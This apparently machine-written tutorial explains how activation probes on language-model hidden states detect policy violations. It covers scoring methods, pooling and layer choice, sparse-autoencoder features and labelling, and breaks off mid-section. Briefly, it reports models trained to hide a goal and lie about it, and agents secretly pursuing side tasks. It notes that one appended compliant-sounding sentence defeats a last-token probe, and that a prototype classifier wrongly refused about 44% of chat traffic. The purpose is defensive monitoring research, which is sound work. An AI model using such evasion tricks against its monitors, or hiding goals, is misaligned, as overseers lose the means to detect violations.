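# Using the internal representations of language models to detect and steer policy-violating behaviour

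## What are hidden states, and why read them to find rule-breaking?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Companies build chat assistants and coding agents on these models and usually want them to follow certain rules. Enforcing a rule requires detecting when a request or an answer breaks it. Most systems do this by inspecting the text. Another approach inspects the numbers the model computes while processing the text, which are called hidden states or activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and returns a score, and a high enough score raises an alarm.

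### What counts as a violation

A model's deployer is the company or person who puts it into use. The deployer's policy is the full statement of which requests and responses it permits and which it prohibits, and a rule is one clause of that policy.

Hardly any deployer wants a model to help with malware or bombs, and developers train their models to refuse such requests from anyone. But some rules make sense only for one product. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls these purpose-specific restrictions. Its example is an assistant named Recipe Master, which must refuse questions unrelated to recipes. Asking it for one reason to recycle breaks its rules, though the question would be harmless almost anywhere else.

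Violations of purpose-specific rules are hard to detect because the request itself looks innocent. The rules also vary widely. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) mentions a company's internal policies and the intellectual property of particular firms, and criticises the usual training data for detectors for covering only broad topics such as "cybercrime" or "misinformation". Sometimes a violation depends on a number. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) gives the example of a data-protection rule that requires deletion within ninety days. Keeping a record for four hundred days violates this rule but would be allowed under a two-year limit.

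### One request, token by token

Suppose a meal-kit company runs a customer-service assistant. Its policy allows questions about recipes and orders but forbids legal advice. A customer writes, "My landlord kept my deposit. Can I sue him?"

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The company's instructions go in as tokens too, ahead of the customer's message. Each token gets a starting vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what their layers do. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token and adds the result back to it. The running total, which is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual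 stream. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part takes information from the residual stream of one token and adds it to that of another, so the vector at "sue" can come to carry information about the landlord and about the ban on legal advice several hundred tokens earlier. The other part, a small neural network called an MLP, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

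A hidden state is the vector of numbers that one layer of the model outputs for one token. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues give 3,000 to 8,000 as typical for models with seven or eight billion parameters. A 20-token message in a model with 32 layers and 4,000 numbers per state produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.5 million numbers. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so many detectors use the state at the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole message.

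### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the products, plus a constant:

$$s = w_0 + w^\top h$$

To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the monitored model, records the hidden states, and adjusts the probe's weights until violations score high and harmless cases score low. The monitored model does not change. More elaborate ways of computing the score all produce a number too, and the deployer picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it.

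Here are ten requests to the meal-kit assistant, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Request | Asks for legal advice? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Can I sue my landlord over my deposit? | yes | 0.95 |
| Write a letter threatening my boss with court. | yes | 0.85 |
| Is this clause in my lease valid? | yes | 0.70 |
| What is a court bouillon? | no | 0.65 |
| Do I need a licence to sell home-made jam? | yes | 0.60 |
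| My box came late. Can I have a refund? | no | 0.40 |
| Next door's plums fall in my garden. Are they mine to cook? | yes | 0.30 |
| Which kits are gluten-free? | no | 0.20 |
| How long do I roast a chicken? | no | 0.10 |
| What can replace eggs in a cake? | no | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags four of the five violations, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, the one about court bouillon (a poaching broth), so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 removes the false alarm, which lowers the FPR to zero, but the probe then misses the jam question too, and the TPR falls to 60%.

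AUROC measures the ranking and ignores the threshold. It is the chance that a random violating case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a violating case and $S^-$ that of a harmless one. The table allows 25 such pairs. The violating request wins 22 of them, which makes the AUROC 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Since AUROC has no threshold in it, a detector can have a good one and still raise too many false alarms at every setting the deployer would find useful.

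### Three places to look

The simplest detector uses only the words in a text. It might be a list of banned terms, or a classifier that counts words and ignores their order (a "bag of words"). It would probably wrongly flag the court bouillon and miss the plums.

A guard model is a separate language model that reads the text and classifies it as allowed or not. An LLM judge does the same job, but is a general-purpose model following a written instruction. Many guard models detect only a fixed list of harms, so they can't enforce rules specific to, say, a recipe company. In *DynaGuard* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland and Capital One trained policy-conditioned guards, which take the deployer's own policy as part of the input.

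A guard or a judge is expensive to run because it has to process every message from scratch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that one about as capable as the monitored model may double the total cost. Most of the money spent on monitoring goes on harmless traffic.

Reading hidden states adds little computation, because the monitored model already computes them to produce its answer. A linear probe on a 4,000-number state does about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a model with eight billion parameters does roughly eight billion. Copying the states out also takes little time. Gao timed this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and found no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight at once, though the timing excludes the probe itself. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface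 normally gets only text back, so the provider would have to run the probe.

Sadhu and colleagues compared several detection methods on the same regulatory cases from twenty domains, after deleting the field that gave away each outcome. A bag-of-words classifier without access to the rules reached an AUROC of 0.896. An LLM judge with eight billion parameters reached 0.901, and the best of four general safety guards reached 0.908. A policy-conditioned guard scored 0.943 and a simple linear probe scored 0.952, which the researchers count as a tie.

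That comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples from the same collection, while the guards and the judge had none. When the researchers held out each of eleven datasets in turn and trained the probe on the others, its average score fell to 0.728, the same as that of a bag-of-words classifier under the same conditions. The results varied widely by dataset. The probe scored 0.783 against the classifier's 0.523 on the regulatory cases, but 0.549 against 0.865 on a set of legal questions. Because accuracy depends on the data, cost is a stronger argument for probes.

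### Concepts as directions

Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A linear probe's weights define a direction in that space, and its weighted sum measures how far along that direction the point lies. Using a probe to detect legal advice works well only if there is a direction along which points lie further out the more a text has to do with legal advice.

The hope that such directions exist goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differed by about as much, and in about the same direction, as those for "man" and "woman", as though gender were a fixed step in one direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name "probes", applied them to image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a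 network. In one large image model, the probes' error in identifying the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layers measured.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to safety in large language models. They gave a language model texts that differed in a concept such as honesty, recorded its hidden states, and fitted a linear model to find the direction in those states that corresponded to the concept. They used such directions both to monitor the language model and to change its behaviour.

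The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and some represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as a feature it doesn't cover.

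Lee and colleagues would prefer that people claim linear representation for one feature at a time. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given set of texts, if some linear function of the hidden states at that layer predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

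The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. The model already contained the information, but the first researchers to look for it used labels that didn't match how the model represented the pieces. A deployer who trains a probe for "off-topic" could easily make the same mistake.

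The results for safety are fairly promising. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction at one well-chosen layer separated safe from unsafe content across fields including law, finance and education, and in 16 languages besides English. The best layer is often near the middle of the model; one study in the survey, which covered refusal and truthfulness among other traits, found it was the 15th of 28. But "unsafe" is a broad concept that appears throughout the training data. A concept like "outside the remit of this meal-kit assistant" may or may not have its own direction, so this has to be tested for each model.

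A probe can work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. For example, the hidden states may encode that a request breaks a rule without this affecting the model's answer. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the hidden states and check that the output changes.

### The information limit

It is tempting to think of hidden states as the model's private thoughts, containing things that the text conceals. For a fixed model this is wrong, and Gao gives a short proof. Let $O$ be all the text that the model has processed, $Y$ the fact of whether it contains a violation, and $A = f_\theta(O)$ the hidden states, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Then

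$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The hidden states contain no information about the violation beyond what is in the full text, because the text determines them. Any decision rule $h(A)$ based on hidden states is therefore also a rule based on text, namely $h(f_\theta(O))$, so the best possible text detector does at least as well as the best possible probe.

The best possible text detector could contain a full copy of the monitored model. Real text detectors have limited size and training data, so their performance depends heavily on how the information is laid out. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw file shown as hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to run.

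They also found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the error of a linear probe dropped from 8% on the raw image to 2% after layers that had received no training. The layers' random weights contained no information about digits, but they transformed the pixels into a form that a linear classifier could use.

In Gao's experiments, adding hidden states to a text-based detector improved detection on two tasks but not a third. The first task was to spot messages about high-stakes situations. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector using word features caught 38% of them, and adding hidden states raised that to 64%. The second task was to predict whether a model would refuse a request. The text detector for this task also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and adding hidden states raised the detection rate from 61% to 72%. Hidden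 states added nothing on the third task, which was to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its data.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study of tools that describe hidden states in words, notes that access to a model's internals has repeatedly helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript alone is enough to answer the question. In one benchmark it cites, with 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, tools that used only text beat tools that read the models' internals.

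The proof holds the weights fixed, which matters when the question is about the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One was telling the truth, and the other had been trained to have the goal and was lying. Their transcripts had the same form, so the text could not show which model was lying. A probe on the hidden states told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. The extra information came from the weights, which had shaped the hidden states but which a reader of the transcript could not see.

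The text each detector gets also matters. The same researchers tested probes on agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. The probes scored 0.987 and the best text monitor scored 0.977, but that monitor did not see the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) or its reasoning. The hidden states can carry traces of whatever the agent has processed, so some of the probes' lead may come from text that the monitor never received.

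Some violations show up in neither the model's output nor its hidden states. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) collects cases in which an agent's action looks proper but breaks a company rule because of a fact the agent never saw. If the meal-kit company forbids refunds to accounts under fraud review, and the assistant refunds one without checking the database that records the review status, no probe will find the violation, so the detector needs access to the database.

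## How does a classifier turn hidden states into a score?

A probe detects any trace a violation leaves in the hidden states by reducing thousands of numbers per token to one score. The method that needs the least compute takes two averages and subtracts one from the other, and more elaborate methods rarely perform much better.

### Difference of means

To fit this kind of probe, a researcher keeps one hidden state per labelled text and averages the states in each class. The direction $d$ runs from the compliant average $\mu^-$ to the violating average $\mu^+$, and the score measures how far along it a new state $h$ lies:

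$$d = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|}, \qquad s(h) = d^\top h$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a violating average of (4, 2) and a compliant average of (1, −2). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). The violating average then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and the compliant average scores −1.0. A threshold halfway between them is 1.5. A new request with the state (3, 1) scores 2.6, so the probe flags it.

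When the threshold is at the midpoint, the probe flags exactly the states that are closer to the violating average than to the compliant one. For example, it flags the state (3, 1), which is 1.4 from the violating average and 3.6 from the compliant one.

Contrastive pairs suit this method because the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses pairs in which the assistant begins the same true statement, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The system prompt calls the assistant honest in one text and deceptive in the other. The probed words are identical, so any difference between the averages comes from the system prompt.

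The method also needs few examples. On the regulatory cases described earlier, Sadhu and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.888 with two pairs per domain, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty. Using medians instead of means made no real difference.

### Logistic regression

The difference of means ignores how much the states vary within each class. Suppose that in both classes the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A gap of 3 in the first number is then weaker evidence than it looks, because states within the same class often differ by that much. If both classes are bell-shaped with this same spread, the best direction divides each gap by that number's variance, which gives (3/4, 4/1) = (0.75, 4). The second number now gets over five times the weight of the first, compared with only a third more under the difference of means.

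Logistic regression learns such weights from examples. It converts the linear score $s = w_0 + w^\top h$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and chooses the weights that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant text. Confident mistakes cost the most: giving a violation a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, while giving it 0.99 costs 0.01. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,000 weights and a few hundred examples could almost always separate its training data perfectly, even if someone had assigned the labels at random.

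Logistic regression usually scores higher than the difference of means, though by small margins. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using test data unlike the training data. The best logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high-stakes conversations, compared with 0.696 and 0.737 for the best mean-difference probe. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, a mean-difference probe scored highest, at 0.879. They also cite earlier work on truthfulness in which the difference of means did worse than logistic regression in a seven-billion-parameter model but about as well in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

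Sadhu and colleagues found that logistic regression matched or beat the simpler difference of means even when labels were scarce. This held at every size they tried from 2 to 200 pairs, though the lead at ten pairs was only 0.003. The difference of means is still attractive to a deployer who must refit a probe often, because it needs no penalty tuning or training loop.

### Distance from compliant examples

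Both of these methods need examples of violations, and a deployer with a new rule may have none. An alternative is to describe what compliant states look like and score each new state by how unusual it is. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average compliant state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. An equivalent procedure is whitening, which rescales the space until compliant states vary equally in every direction and then measures ordinary distance.

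Take the compliant average (1, −2) again, with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. The state (3, 0) is displaced from the average by (2, 2), an ordinary distance of 2.83. Its whitened distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{4} + \tfrac{2^2}{1}} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$$

The displacement is the same in both numbers, but the second adds four times as much to the sum because compliant states vary less in that number.

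Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tried a variant of this, detecting harmful requests by their distance from ordinary requests for help. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance separated vectors for 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts far better than the distance without rescaling.

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. For states of 4,000 numbers it has about eight million distinct entries, and an estimate from only a few hundred examples has no inverse. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping only the variances, as in the example above, and applies the distance to the change in a state from one layer to the next. *TrajGuard* (2026) compresses the states to their main directions of variation and then regularises the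 smaller matrix.

A distance also doesn't measure the direction in which a state has moved. The state (−1, −4) is displaced from the compliant average by (−2, −2), so its distance is also 2.24, even though it lies on the opposite side from the violations and the difference of means would give it a score of −3.8. A classifier that uses distance could therefore flag a harmless customer for being the first to write in Portuguese.

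In the whitening procedure summarised in Papernotes' *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, developers still use a small mixed set of compliant and violating cases to pick the layer and the threshold. In *kNNGuard*, Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) take a related approach, storing a small bank of examples and comparing each new state with its nearest neighbours.

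### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of features, so it can fail when whether one feature indicates a violation depends on another. Suppose the meal-kit company requires an allergy warning on every recipe with nuts and forbids the warning on all other recipes. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the recipe has nuts and −1 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the answer includes the warning and −1 if it doesn't. An answer breaks the rule when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ separates the violations from the compliant answers, but $-x_1x_2$ does, because it is 1 for both kinds of violation and −1 otherwise.

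If the monitored model has already worked out the combination and represents it as a direction of its own, a linear probe is enough. If not, the probe has to do some of the work. A small MLP computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and adds up the rest with a second set of weights:

$$s = w_0 + w^\top \max(0,\; Uh + b)$$

A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and updates a summary vector $r_t$ at each one, for example with $r_t = \tanh(Uh_t + Vr_{t-1} + b)$. Its score can therefore depend on whether a warning came before or after a recipe. A detector can also return several scores at once. Rozenfeld and colleagues detect small elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or processing a payment, and then combine them using rules.

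Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with products like the one in the nut example. Their probe is a polynomial in the hidden state:

$$P_n(h) = w_0 + w^\top h + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r^{[k]}\big(h^\top u_r^{[k]}\big)^k$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects the state onto $R$ learned directions $u_r$, raises each result to the power $k$, and adds them up with weights $\lambda_r$. This keeps the probe small because 64 directions in a 4,000-number state need about 256,000 weights, whereas a separate weight for every pair of numbers would need 16 million.

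The terms are trained one at a time, starting with the linear probe, which is then frozen while the second-order term is trained to improve on it, and so on up to the fifth order. The earlier terms work as a classifier without the later ones, so scoring can stop early on easy cases. With a cut-off of 0.1, the classifier flags a request at once if the linear part gives it a probability of 0.98, and passes one that gets 0.03. A request at 0.6 goes on to the second-order term, and to the third if the result is still unclear.

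The tests used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to fool a classifier. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts the classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Monitored model | Linear | MLP | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
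| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial classifier beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. With early stopping, it often matched its full accuracy while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on held-out prompts from the training collection but ten to twelve points lower on the separate test set, a drop far larger than the gain from any change of classifier.

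In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) also found that changing a probe's classifier does not make up for the wrong training data. Schwarz replaced a difference of means with logistic regression, a small MLP and another nonlinear classifier, all fitted to the same hidden states. On paired harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic, the replacements raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful requests.

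### From many tokens to one score

So far we have used one hidden state per text, but a real message has one for every token. Suppose nineteen of a message's twenty tokens score −1.0, one scores 2.6, and the threshold is still 1.5. The probe flags the message if it uses the maximum score, 2.6, but not if it uses the mean, (2.6 − 19)/20 = −0.82.

Taking the maximum token score catches a violation confined to a few words, but any harmless token can trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others, the probe would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless twenty-token messages and 63% of harmless thousand-token ones. Taking the mean score lets a user hide a forbidden request by diluting it with harmless text.

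Softmax pooling is a compromise. It averages all the token scores $s_t$ but gives high scores more weight:

$$s = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}}$$

The temperature $\phi$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. For the twenty-token message, the results are as follows.

| Pooling | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.82 |
| Softmax, $\phi$ = 5 | −0.65 |
| Softmax, $\phi$ = 1 | 1.37 |
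| Softmax, $\phi$ = 0.5 | 2.55 |
| Maximum | 2.60 |

In practice the deployer would set the threshold on pooled scores, so the 1.37 might not exceed it. A suitable temperature depends on the scale of the token scores. When the temperature is too low, softmax behaves like a maximum. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which used probes to classify short stories, softmax often put nearly all the weight on a single token.

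Attention pooling learns where to look separately from what to look for. One set of weights, $\theta_q$, decides how much each token counts, and another, $\theta_v$, scores it:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\, \theta_v^\top h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top h_t}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_q^\top h_j}}$$

Another option is to average the scores within a sliding window of, say, 40 tokens and take the highest average, so that one stray high-scoring token isn't enough to raise an alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that combines the windows with a softmax. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many alarms on very long inputs, so they replaced its softmax with a maximum.

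Some probes pool the tokens' hidden states into one vector and then score it. With mean pooling, a linear probe gives the same result if it scores each token first and then averages the scores, but with max pooling the order matters. For example, if a probe has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.5, two tokens with hidden states (5, −3) and (−2, 3) score 0.6 and 1.2, so neither triggers an alarm. Taking the maximum in each dimension gives (5, 3), which scores 5.4 and triggers one.

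The best pooling method varies between experiments, mostly because the evidence appears in different parts of the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Bajwa and Poesio found the same for high stakes but the reverse for sycophancy. Their sycophantic and honest replies followed one template and differed only near the end, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan", so averaging over the tokens diluted the difference.

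On the regulatory cases, Sadhu and colleagues got 0.952 from the last token, 0.885 from the maximum and 0.853 from the mean over all tokens. The best method can vary even within one study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences, and got its best results from the last token for environmental topics and from the maximum for social and governance topics.

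### Which tokens, which layer

A probe on the user's prompt can flag a request before the model answers it. A probe on the response can detect a violation that follows an innocent question, and it can still use information about the prompt, which attention carries into the response's hidden states.

Bajwa and Poesio chose which tokens to average according to where each behaviour appears. For deception and sycophancy, they used only the assistant's reply. The system prompt would have ruined the deception probe because it contains the words "honest" and "deceptive", which reveal the label. For high stakes, they used everything the user and assistant wrote but removed the formatting tokens that mark turns. These tokens made up 53% of a training example and were the same in both classes, so they only diluted the average.

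Relying on the last token makes a probe sensitive to how the text ends, which anyone who can write the last line could exploit. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the case instead of before it, their probe's AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end reversed the probe's verdict on 72% of the violations it had caught, compared with 3% for a detector based on word counts. The same kind of sentence at the start changed almost nothing.

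Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at every layer and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. For the 32-layer Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute, since judging sycophancy requires combining the reply with the truth of the user's claim. The exact layer can make little difference. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 in cross-validation. But a choice made for one model doesn't carry over to another. For high stakes, McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is proportionally much earlier than layer 20 of 32.

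Searching for the best layer also makes a probe look better than it is. Sadhu and colleagues replaced their fitted direction with a random one and used the same procedure to choose among 17 layers. The random direction averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on the test cases. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the real difference between the classes, and the search finds a layer where the overlap is large. Their probe's AUROC of 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.71 rather than 0.5, the usual chance level. Few studies of probes report such a baseline, so their AUROCs are hard to compare.

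Probes can also take their input from different points within a layer. Most use the residual stream, but some use only the attention output. On the regulatory cases, probes scored 0.956 on the attention output, 0.951 on the MLP output and 0.952 on the residual stream, differences too small to guide a choice.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns without labels, by reconstructing the original states from the active features. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, and a probe can use them as its input. The features add no information beyond what is in the hidden states, just as hidden states add none beyond what is in the text, but in both cases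 the new form may be easier for a classifier to use.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes such a detector. Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models, and Rakuten is a Japanese internet company that wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents. The detector runs an eight-billion-parameter Llama model alongside the one that answers users, and takes the hidden state $h$ of each token at layer 12. The encoder of the SAE turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and keeps only the strongest:

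$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h)$$

A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' real data, so the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes lost less accuracy on the real messages than probes on the raw hidden states did. The SAE probes reached an F1 of 96%, while the same Llama model reached 51% when asked to find the personal data. Larger models used as judges performed about as well as the SAE probes but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

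Still, this detector saves less computation than probes usually do, because Rakuten has to run a second model on every message. It also requires training an SAE, whose encoder performs about 134 million multiplications per token, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe. The encoder still adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the Llama model.

Other evidence on SAEs is mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data, the conditions where they expected interpretable features to help most. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that SAE features outperformed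 both hidden-state probes and bags of words on most of its tasks.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from the negative results: a larger difference between training and real data, fewer features, labels for individual tokens, and a large amount of Japanese text, which the Llama model handles less well. The last explanation is consistent with Goodfire's own tests, in which SAE probes no longer did better when the data was only in English.

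The developers fine-tuned a much smaller language model for the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them when finding half of the piece was enough. Goodfire argues that the probes are easier to adapt when requirements change. Once the second model is running, Rakuten can add a detector for another kind of data with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing detectors, whereas a fine-tuned model would need to be retrained or used alongside another model.

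## Where do the labels come from?

Every example used to train a probe needs a label for whether it breaks the rule. Real violations are rare and arrive unlabelled, so developers have to produce labels some other way. Every method introduces errors, and a probe will learn any error that recurs often enough.

### From a written constitution to labelled conversations

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic generates labelled data in several steps from a "constitution", a document that lists in ordinary language the content a model may and may not produce. One constitution, on chemical weapons, permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but prohibits help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

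1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, writes queries that cover the constitution's categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. A second prompted model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Further processing translates and paraphrases the texts, varies the system prompts, and wraps queries in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The meaning stays the same, so the label carries over.
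5. The helpful-only model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including attacks that take several turns.
6. The developers add pools of harmless text collected from contractors.

The developers label a text as harmful if they asked for a harmful one. Nobody has to read the texts to label them, which keeps the cost of labelling low. The developers can also change the policy by editing the constitution and generating the data again. However, a text may not match the request. The filter in step 3 catches refusals, but an answer too vague or too wrong to help anyone could still be labelled "harmful".

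Gaps in the constitution cause errors too. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting wrong refusals. Their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They greatly expanded the harmless categories for a later version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They also reset the thresholds, added more transformations and switched to the chemical-weapons constitution, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the expanded categories.

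Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers were fine-tuned language models, but the same data can train probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They also tested classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of the monitored model. These did as well on the separate test set as some fully retrained models but had a clearly higher loss on validation data, so a developer who compared the classifiers only on validation data would have underrated them.

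### Pairs written for one rule

A deployer with one narrow rule can write contrastive pairs by hand. For the meal-kit company's ban on legal advice, a pair might be "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" and "Can I keep this ragù for a week?" The author knows which text breaks the rule, so the labels are likely to be right. But the texts may also differ in other ways. If landlords appear only in the violating texts, the probe may learn to detect mentions of landlords. A better partner for the first text would be "Can I cook the vegetarian kit for my landlord?"

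Length can also reveal the label. Sadhu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.566 from length alone on the regulatory cases. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checks for such cues. Its probes distinguish prompts that test a model from prompts in ordinary use, and the researchers compared them with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. They also labelled one dataset in two ways, by whether the answer was correct and by whether the context was a test, and got a separate probe from each labelling.

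Ten labelled pairs can be enough to fit a direction, but a working detector needs more labels. Sadhu and colleagues used two further sets of labelled cases, one to choose the layer and one to set the threshold.

The two classes don't have to be the same size. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on only a few positive examples. On average, adding many negative examples worked better than keeping the classes balanced. This suits deployers, who usually have plenty of harmless traffic to use as negatives.

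### Eliciting one concept at a time

In GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues labelled the individual concepts that their rules combine, rather than whole violations. They used 23 concepts, including threats, taxation and payment tools, and had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts for each, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me."

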